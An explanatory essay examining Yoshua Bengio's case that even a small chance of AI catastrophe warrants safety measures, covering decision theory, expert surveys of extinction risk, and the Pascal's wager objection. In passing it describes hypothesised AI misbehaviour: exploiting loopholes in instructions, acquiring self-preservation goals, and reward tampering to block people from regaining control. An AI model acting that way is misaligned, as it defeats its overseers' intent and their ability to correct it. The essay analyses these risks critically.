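# Yoshua Bengio's argument that a small probability of AI catastrophe justifies major action

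## Bengio's argument and the decision rules behind it

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping develop deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. Since 2023 he has argued that even a small chance of catastrophe from advanced AI justifies large investments in safety research, regulation and international treaties, because the harm would be so great.

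Bengio uses "catastrophe" to mean an outcome that kills a large fraction of humanity or severely damages human rights and democracy. Extinction is the extreme case. He worries about superhuman systems, meaning systems that outperform people on a vast array of tasks. People could use such systems for terrible purposes, or lose control of them, so that the systems pursue goals nobody intended and nobody can stop them.

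### Two essays and a change of mind

Bengio makes the argument most fully in two posts on his website. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023) answers 22 questions from an imagined sceptic, and he later added a 23rd. He wrote it partly for himself, hoping that someone would convince him there was no need to worry. A year of public debate followed, much of it with his friend Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, who sees the matter very differently. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024) replies, group by group, to the objections Bengio had met.

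Bengio came to the subject late. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, another 2023 post, he recalled reading a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which warns about machines that people cannot control. He followed the reasoning but carried on as before, since human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him more than its mistakes, and he cut his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20. In an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) called his old attitude "motivated reasoning". He deserves a hearing because he turned against the direction of his own life's work, but his change of mind is not evidence that his premises are true.

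### The argument in four steps

Stripped of its replies to critics, the argument runs as follows.

1. Superhuman AI may arrive soon.
2. Nobody knows how to make such AI reliably safe.
3. If it is unsafe, the harm could be extreme, up to human extinction.
4. So even a low probability of that harm demands attention and preventive measures.

The opening premise depends on the word "may". In the FAQ Bengio gave 5 to 20 years as a 95% confidence interval, but in the later 2023 post he attached 90% confidence to the same range, so the figures are best treated as rough. His reasons for the premise are more general. Brains are biological machines, and he knows of no evidence that other machines cannot match them. Computers can also pool what they learn by exchanging trillions of parameters, while people exchange a few dozen bits a second in speech. Laws and treaties take years or decades to put in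 place, so a fair chance of early arrival is reason enough to begin, even if early arrival is not likely.

Bengio supported the premise about safety by describing how an AI could come to defeat the purpose of its instructions. Someone gives an AI a goal and describes in ordinary language what it must not do. This works while the goal is easy to reach under every reasonable reading of that description. When the two conflict, the AI searches for a reading that satisfies the description's wording but defeats its purpose, as lawyers do with a tax code, and a more capable AI will find more such readings. Self-preservation could arise in the same way, because an AI that has been switched off can't reach any goal, or a person could program it in. Even if an AI were perfectly obedient, a government or company could use it to dominate everyone else.

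Bengio has recently qualified this premise. Fortune (2026) reported in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his own research pointed to a technical solution, in which engineers could build safe agents on a system that only estimates what is true and has no goals. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he was convinced such a path exists. He also granted that nobody, himself included, can guarantee that the companies' present methods will fail. In September, Bengio complained in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admit to catastrophic risks and "offer no convincing technical solutions". These statements are compatible, but together they change the premise from "nobody knows how" to something closer to "nobody has yet shown", which describes a missing assurance and does not predict failure.

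The first three steps are claims about the world. The fourth is a conclusion about what to do, which follows only if we add a rule for acting on those claims. This step contains two conclusions, one stronger than the other. The weaker is that even a low-probability event with such stakes "should rationally demand our attention", as Bengio wrote in the 2024 essay. Few people would deny this, and it requires little of anyone. The stronger is that we should take preventive measures that bind companies and governments, which is a much greater burden. Bengio himself does not think the probability is tiny, and he cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 5%. He appeals to small probabilities as a fallback, for readers who think that figure is far too high.

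### Unlikely, uncertain, and the burden of proof

Question 17 of the FAQ raises a common objection. Rational people discount risks that are remote in time or that nobody can model, so they should more or less ignore extinction by AI, which is both. Bengio agrees that uncertainty should count, and gives it as one reason he cares about the harms AI does now. But he says the size of the harm should count too, and that "unlikely" and "uncertain" are different things. Calling an event unlikely means believing it will probably not happen. An uncertain event may be broadly plausible even though the details are missing. He says the sensible response in that case is to work on the details, and that it is a mistake to dismiss the whole scenario.

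This is right, but it mainly supports research and gives less support to costly restrictions. Suppose one expert is sure that the chance of catastrophe is 2%, and another thinks it could be anything from almost nothing to 10%, averaging 2%. If both must decide today and both go by the average, they should make the same choice. The second expert's uncertainty matters only if she can reduce it before deciding or if she thinks unknown odds are bad in themselves.

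Bengio also puts the burden of proof on those who say "no worry." Given a plausible argument for danger and very high stakes, he wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to fear, and he finds that most reassuring arguments fall well short. The idea has a history in environmental regulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a statement from the 1998 Wingspread conference that places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity rather than on the public. Defenders of this rule ask for proof of safety to some agreed standard, not absolute proof. They reason that approving a lethal product may do much more harm than losing the benefits of a harmless one.

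In his 2023 post, Bengio illustrated the same asymmetry with two physicists. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare. Fermi's caution suits a scientist deciding what to believe, but someone deciding what to do is better served by Szilard's. Bengio asks for systems that are "demonstrably safe" without naming an acceptable level of risk, and how hard it is to meet that burden of proof depends on the level chosen.

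### Three rules for acting on a small probability

Three different rules do the work of the missing step in Bengio's writings, and he moves between them without marking the change.

One is expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Bengio measures risk this way in the 2024 essay, when he answers the comparison with Pascal's wager. As a rule for action it reads:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

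Here p₀ is the status-quo risk, the probability of catastrophe if society takes no new measures; p₁ is the probability with the measure in place; L is the loss; and C is the cost of the measure, including any benefits it delays or prevents. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance that everyone dies amounts to 400 million expected deaths. A measure that cuts the chance from 5% to 4% saves 80 million lives in expectation, although no one could identify those 80 million people, because either everyone dies or no one does. A measure that leaves the chance at 5% saves no one in expectation. The rule depends on how much the measure reduces the risk, which Bengio's slogan about small probabilities leaves out.

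Elsewhere he invokes the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which uncertainty about a grave harm is no reason to delay preventing it. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This version is weaker than its reputation suggests, because it rules out only one reason for delay and the word "cost-effective" still allows states to weigh costs.

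The philosopher Stephen Gardiner developed something stronger in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). He began from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is a poor guide to life in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5: maximin picks the former, even if the 15 is almost certain. So Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, confined it to cases that meet four conditions:

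- nobody can estimate the likelihoods with any confidence;
- the people deciding care little for gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

If Bengio's premises hold, unchecked development of superhuman AI could realistically have an unacceptable outcome. His argument only partly meets the condition about likelihoods. He says that no one has quantitative models of these events, which fits Gardiner's principle, but he also treats the survey's 5% as an important signal, which does not. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because Bengio thinks safe AI could bring immense benefits in medicine and many other areas, and he wants them. His case fits only on Jonathan Aldred's proposed reading, in which some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Philosophers also disagree about whether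 precaution has a single formula. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle does not match people's intuitions and that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation do better.

The remaining rule is a risk limit, a probability of catastrophe above which an activity is ruled out whatever its benefits. In October 2025, Bengio said that extinction or the destruction of democracy would be so bad that even a 1% chance is "not acceptable" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). In the April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he again said that a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was "not acceptable to me". He said this to explain why the companies' safety methods do not satisfy him and why researchers should try several approaches at once, not to propose a ban. Applied as a risk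 limit, however, his statement would rule out any activity with a 1% chance of catastrophe. The word "even" in the October statement also implies that his limit is below 1%, but he does not give a figure.

Expected loss and a risk limit can give opposite answers. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people and a 99% chance of producing medical advances that save 200 million lives. It passes on expected loss, because the expected deaths are 80 million and the expected lives saved are 198 million. It fails any risk limit below 1%, and would still fail if the advances saved 2 billion lives. Expected loss can also be the stricter rule. Suppose the limit is one in a thousand and a system's risk is one in two thousand. A cheap test that halves the risk would save 2 million lives in expectation, so it is well worth its cost under expected loss. The limit gives no reason to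 run the test, because the system already meets it.

### Whether decision theory leads to precaution

In the 2024 essay, Bengio wrote that rational people should follow "scientific decision theory, which leads to the precautionary principle". Taken at face value, this claim is too strong, because the standard theory sometimes supports taking the risk. Under that theory, people should maximise expected utility: they should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Applied to public policy, this is cost-benefit analysis. It sometimes supports precaution because catastrophes have enormous negative values, and some writers conclude that precaution is already "built in" and needs no principle of its own.

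In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) gives an example in which the two differ. An "industrious" policy places no limits on carbon emissions. A "precautionary" policy limits them, which lowers the chance of disastrous warming but gives up some prosperity. For future people, a disaster has a value of −10,000 under either policy.

| Policy | Chance of disaster | Value if no disaster | Expected utility | Value with extra weight on worse outcomes |
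|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrious | 5% | 500 | −25 | about −764 |
| Precautionary | 1% | 0 | −100 | about −248 |

The industrious policy has the higher expected utility, even though the other policy cuts the chance of disaster by four-fifths. The last column applies a rule that Buchak defends as equally rational. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the improvement that the better outcome brings, multiplied by a function of the better outcome's probability. Where the standard theory uses the probability p, a cautious person might use p raised to the power 2.5. The worst 5% of cases then get about 12% of the weight, and the other policy ranks higher. So Bengio's inference needs a further premise. There are at least three candidates, and his texts support some more than others.

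The rule that needs the fewest assumptions combines irreversibility with the chance to learn. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when one option cannot be undone and waiting may bring knowledge, the options that can be undone deserve extra value. This holds even for someone who is not averse to risk. Suppose launching a system now brings a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is not, with a 5% chance that it is not. Launching is worth 95 − 50 = 45 on average, so simple cost-benefit analysis favours it. If a year's research costing 5 would reveal whether the system is safe, then waiting and launching only if it is safe is worth 95 − 5 = 90 on average.

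Bengio makes most of the points in this argument but does not connect them. In his 2023 post he warns against waiting until "irreversible damage is done", and in the 2024 essay he would accept a cure for cancer "a bit later" in exchange for research on control. The argument's result depends on how much researchers would learn during a delay. If they can learn to control powerful systems only by building them, as the sceptic in Bengio's FAQ suspects, waiting is less valuable.

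Aversion to unknown odds is another candidate. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one whose mixture is unknown, and a society with the same preference might do more to avoid a danger when its probability is unclear. Bengio's method does not include this aversion, even though his emphasis on uncertainty suggests it. In the FAQ he tells readers who are unsure of the probabilities to average over them, and in his later post he recommends "the Bayesian approach of aggregating all the views". Anyone who averages in this way treats unknown odds exactly like known odds with the same mean.

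One could defend the appeal to uncertainty by arguing that the standard theory cannot be applied when no one can supply probabilities. Hopster, writing on climate policy, uses the precautionary principle this way, as the rule for cases where cost-benefit analysis does not give an answer. Bengio could make this argument only if he gave up the 5% figure.

The remaining rule gives extra weight to the worst case, and Bengio's texts come closest to this one. In the 2024 essay, he considers medicine that quickly doubles life expectancy and judges it not worth much if it comes with a risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom. Expected value for people now alive does not support that judgment. Someone with 40 years left who could gain another 70 by accepting a 5% risk of immediate death would expect to live about 104 more years instead of 40. To justify his conclusion, Bengio must count future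 generations, argue that slower and safer development would lead to the same medicine, or give the worst outcome more weight than expected value does. He explicitly makes the second argument. He does the third in the 2023 post, where he writes that the benefits of AI are "not sufficient to compensate" for possible outcomes on the scale of nuclear war.

He offers no argument for this weighting, but Buchak has one that he could use. She argues that reasonable people differ in how much risk they will accept, so anyone who chooses for others without knowing their attitude to risk should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a driver who finds the back seatbelts broken needs the passengers' consent to set off anyway, but not to stop and fix them, even if that makes everyone late. This fits well with Bengio's complaint that AI companies take risks that could harm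 everyone else. Buchak later concluded in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that giving extra weight to worse cases supports the precautionary principle better than aversion to unknown odds does.

The weighting also has limits. It departs from the standard theory, so most economists would not recognise it as the decision theory Bengio appeals to. It also still allows a large enough gain to outweigh safety. If unrestricted emissions were worth 1,100 in Buchak's example instead of 500, even her cautious chooser would go back to the industrious policy. She rejects maximin as unreasonable because it ignores such gains.

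Refusing any 1% chance of catastrophe outright therefore requires the much stronger premise that no benefit can make up for such a risk. The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a rule of this kind, which excludes every option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some floor. Applied strictly, the rule could exclude every option, since halting AI research also carries some chance of catastrophe. Bengio would have to specify a probability of catastrophe that he would accept.

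## How the probability of catastrophe is estimated

Bengio thinks his argument would hold even if the probability of catastrophe were small, but he also thinks the actual probability is not tiny. There are no past cases to count, so he breaks a catastrophe into steps and estimates the probability of each, and he also asks knowledgeable people for a single overall number.

### A poll about four events

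The FAQ opens with a poll. Bengio asks readers for the probabilities of four events, on the assumption that society makes no relevant changes to its structure or regulations:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of preserving itself.
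- D: if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose a reader puts A at 0.5, B at 0.3, C at 0.2 and D at 0.8. The middle term is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.44 × (1 − 0.8) = 4.4%. Another reader who disagrees only about the defences, and puts D at 0.99, gets a risk of 0.22%.

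With these numbers, D matters most. Making A certain would only double the risk, and making B or C certain would do little more, but the risk differs by a factor of 20 between the two views of the defences. Bengio also says the least about D. He points out that society's protections developed against human attackers and that nobody knows how well they would hold against something more intelligent.

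The formula treats B and C as independent once A has happened. They probably aren't, since easy access to such an AI would make both more likely, but this assumption has a limited effect on the result. With the same numbers, the risk would be 3% if B happened whenever C did, and 5% if the two never happened together. The formula's reliance on A is a more serious problem, because it would give zero risk if only the richest companies could build superhuman AI, even though people could lose control of an expensive system too.

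Bengio does not expect anyone to know these probabilities, so he recommends averaging the whole product over a distribution of values, perhaps taken from a poll of experts. In an example with two equally likely cases, the chance of B or C stays at 0.44. In the bad case, A has a probability of 0.9 and the defences fail with a probability of 0.5, so the risk is 19.8%. In the good case, the figures are 0.1 and 0.01, so the risk is 0.04%. The mean risk is 9.9%, but multiplying the averages gives only 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.255 = 5.6%. Multiplying the averages underestimates the risk because it ignores the link between the two probabilities. If superhuman AI arrives quickly, society has less time to prepare its defences.

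### Forecasts that allow for a response

Bengio's poll measures status-quo risk, the probability of catastrophe without new action to prevent it. Most surveys measure the overall probability, which includes the chance that people see the danger coming and act. Suppose the status-quo risk is 10%, and a forecaster sees a 60% chance that governments will adopt measures that cut it to 2%. Her overall forecast is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%. Anyone who takes 5.2% as the status-quo risk will underestimate it by almost half.

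A reader made the same point about asteroids in a comment on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). If we were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened us, the forecast risk would be about zero, but we would still need to deflect it. The reader added that AI has no clear baseline without mitigation, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. Bengio partly addresses this by excluding only changes in regulation and the structure of society, so ordinary safety work by companies counts as part of the status quo.

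Individuals often estimate the risk without saying whether they assume current policies will continue. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three estimates from people who work or have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Only Williams's figure clearly assumes that current policies continue, so the three are not directly comparable.

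### How soon superhuman AI might arrive

Bengio published the poll in June 2023, so the deadline for event A is June 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have a strong measured record of predicting short-term events. It asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. It defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

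The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it does happen, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Together these figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, and less by 2033. By contrast, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033 for even odds, and their definition also covered physical jobs. Their view puts A at about one half, if a midsize company could afford the system.

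The panel's dates seem too late. In the same survey, the experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Still, raising A from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies the risk by only 2.5, and the disagreement about defences changes it by much more.

### What surveys and forecasters have found

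Most published figures skip the steps and go straight to the outcome. The medians below are for outcomes that differ in severity and deadline.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
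| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 10% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

Bengio's 5% comes from a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. The 5% is the median answer of the 1,321 who answered the question in the table. Another 661 estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The two medians are inconsistent with each other, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause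 the outcome. But the wording affected the answers less than the medians suggest. The share who said at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10% because people answer in round numbers.

The response rate was 15%, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gives good reasons in its *FAQ* to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

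Calculating expected loss by Bengio's method of averaging also calls for the mean rather than the median. The mean answer to the same question was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean and median can differ a lot when opinions do, because a few very high estimates can push up the mean. For example, forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 10% have a median of 1% and a mean of 3.7%. By quoting the median, Bengio makes his case with the more cautious figure, which is also well below his own estimate. In 2023 he spoke of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

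RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey with an open question about what worried researchers most. Only about 3% raised existential risk. This is compatible with a 5% estimate of extinction, since a researcher could give that figure when asked and still name misinformation as their main worry. But it suggests that few researchers treat the figure as a reason for alarm.

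The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists spent months trying to change each other's minds, mostly without success. The groups were small, so the 95% confidence interval around the AI experts' median is wide, from about 0.5% to 10%. For a lesser catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. The organisers then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

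*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, has the most current estimates. In its slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In its rapid-progress scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, which is close to the AI that Bengio worries about. The experts' 10% assumes the rapid scenario, so it is not an overall forecast. In the same scenario, they saw about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Bengio's definition of catastrophe includes severe damage to democracy, which the other surveys in the table leave out or cover only under "disempowerment". The risk of catastrophe as he defines it should therefore be higher than the figures for mass death alone.

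The 25% median among the 59 leaders should be discounted the most, because they were attending a summit on existential risk and many had chosen their work because they already thought the danger was serious. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. By contrast, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at below 0.01%, although that figure comes from secondary compilations, not from a statement by LeCun.

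If the survey figures are even roughly right, Bengio's premise that the probability is not tiny holds on nearly every estimate except LeCun's. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not rely on any of these numbers. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no such reference class. People have suggested using animal extinctions or the industrial revolution as one, but neither can be used to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large, unobserved ones, and use physics to work out how large an impact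 would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no comparable theory of technology and politics.

The remaining method is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we cannot tell, even from a good record, whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it. G does the same, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Under the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between forecast and outcome, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F scored better. The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes more heavily, but it would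 still take about a hundred million forecasts.

This point is strong for total scores, but it would be better to check only the events that G puts at 1%. Their true probabilities average 0.5%, so about 10 out of 2,000 such events would happen, while G's forecasts imply 20. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Exaggeration of small risks can therefore be detected in principle, if forecasters make enough such forecasts about events whose outcomes can be known. However, skill at those questions may not carry over to forecasting extinction by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to those forecasts.

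They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They do not examine why forecasters might guess too low. Better surveys would not settle their disagreement with Bengio over the burden of proof. They think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom must justify the estimates, whereas Bengio puts the burden on those who say there is nothing to worry about.

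Bengio had already conceded in his 2024 essay that polls alone are not sufficient to drive policy. He trusted the 5% figure only "to some extent", as one might trust economists' long-term predictions. He still gave it weight because experts' intuitions draw on knowledge they cannot fully spell out. This reasoning is more convincing for some steps in his poll than for others. AI researchers know a good deal about how systems come to pursue unintended goals, but they have no special knowledge of how well armies, hospitals and governments would cope with an attack.

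Forecasters reply that governments cannot avoid guessing. AI Impacts argues that a decision to rush a technology or to regulate it already relies on a guess about the size of the benefits and harms, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than an unacknowledged one. A number is also clearer than a word like "negligible", which people interpret in very different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a guess when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Another reader of their essay asked how they could know that if forecasts are so unreliable.

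Having many forecasts adds little evidence if they all draw on the same material. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the question from Grace and colleagues' survey. Those models learned from much the same text, so their answers are not 241 independent pieces of evidence. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of researchers who read the same papers.

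If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can justifiably say that the probability is 5% or that it is tiny. Bengio would then have to base his premise on his reasons for thinking that AI could acquire dangerous goals. Those reasons make catastrophe hard to rule out, which is a weaker claim than that its probability is "not tiny".

### Belief and plausibility

Asking for a single number may be part of the trouble, because it mixes randomness with ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You can be sure of only one star in six, so your "belief" in rolling a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. Asked for a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you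 have seen.

For AI risk, Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it will not, and how much they do not know. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is one minus the second. To get a probability, Lohn divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves out what the experts do not know.

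| Case | Certain it will happen (belief) | Certain it will not | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling a star | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert with great ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

In a survey, both experts would say 25%. The expert with no ignorance has substantial evidence on each side and would not easily change her mind. The other has almost no evidence, so if she found a little more against catastrophe, enough to raise 0.003 to 0.009, her probability would drop to 10%.

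Lohn also shows that two people with exactly the same belief in catastrophe could give probabilities of 25% and 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. They would disagree only about how strong the case against it is and how much they don't know. Real disagreements probably go further. According to Lohn, concerned forecasters were impressed that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, the kind Bengio makes.

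The method's results can vary widely. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% of their belief to catastrophe. If they leave the rest unassigned because they don't know, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they assign the rest to safety, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts asked for belief and plausibility are still trying to quantify the unknowable. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against.

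Bengio's premise that the probability is "not tiny" is ambiguous. It could mean that there is considerable evidence that catastrophe will happen (high belief), or only that there is little evidence that it won't (high plausibility). His complaint that nobody has shown how to make superhuman AI safe supports high plausibility much better than high belief. That result can't be put directly into an expected-loss calculation, which requires a single probability, because the range between belief and plausibility may extend almost from 0 to 1. Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle fits the result better because it is meant for cases without reliable probabilities.

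## Whether the argument is a form of Pascal's wager

If nobody can determine the probability of catastrophe precisely, Bengio's conclusion may depend almost entirely on the size of the harm. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite loss. Few philosophers accept the wager, so the comparison is a serious criticism.

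### The wager and the mugging

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal treated belief in God as a bet, rather than trying to prove that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the bet as follows, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for any finite values.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Bet against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If p is the probability that God exists, betting on God has an expected value of ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p), where f₁ is the finite payoff if God does not exist. This is infinite for every p above zero, while betting against God has a finite expected value. Evidence about God therefore doesn't change which bet is better unless it reduces p to zero.

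Infinite rewards also make the calculation useless for comparing choices. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which way to bet has half the chance of an infinite reward, but half of infinity is still infinite, so the calculation rates the coin toss as highly as belief. Bostrom (2009) showed in *Pascal's mugging* that finite rewards cause trouble too. In his dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Its contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep the promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days.

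| | Mugger keeps his promise (1 in 10 quadrillion) | Mugger does not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the wallet | about +1,000 quadrillion days | −1 day | about +99 days |
| Keep the wallet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pascal maximises expected utility and puts no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, so he hands over the wallet.

### Bengio's reply, and what it leaves out

Bengio addresses the comparison in his 2024 essay. He grants that if extinction were an infinite loss, people would have to act however small its probability. He argues that his own case is different because the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is not tiny, and the scientific literature contains serious arguments for several kinds of catastrophic risk. The losses also need not be infinite, since many finite losses would be unacceptable. He calls this combination "the usual setting for decision theory".

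Bengio understates his point about finite losses. The mugger can name any reward after hearing Pascal's probability, but the loss Bengio describes is limited by the number of people alive. At the mugger's odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the death of all 8 billion people amounts to less than a millionth of an expected death, which nobody would pay much to avoid.

This protection weakens for anyone who counts future generations. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a stranger in a pub who tells Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint will save humanity from a plague. The descendant gives this a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true. But ten quadrillion people might live in the future, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Even if he allows for a 99% chance that something else later wipes out humanity, it still saves a tenth of a life in expectation.

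Bengio also has evidence, whereas the mugger offers only his word. Hiller and Hasan (2023) argue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* that the mugger's story is itself a reason to doubt him, since a being with such powers would have little need for someone's wallet. Bengio can cite research on reward tampering, in which an AI takes control of the mechanism that scores its behaviour and then has a reason to stop people from regaining control. This research means his warning does not rest on his word alone, but it does not show how often such behaviour would end in catastrophe.

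His reply leaves out the best-known objection to the wager, that there are many possible gods. Some might punish belief in the wrong one, and Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. Hiller and Hasan answer the mugger the same way. Another stranger might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days because he kept his wallet, and Pascal has no reason to think this less likely. They conclude that he may ignore the mugger's offer because an equally likely possibility cancels it out, not because its probability is tiny. By contrast, a frivolous drive has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the two do not cancel out and the driver should count the difference.

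Not building superhuman AI could also be catastrophic, because humanity might die out from something that such an AI could have prevented. Leben argues in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020) that if both catastrophes are plausible and infinitely bad, they cancel out, and the ordinary benefits of AI then favour building it. But infinity minus infinity is undefined, not zero, and finite losses of the same size cancel only if they are equally likely.

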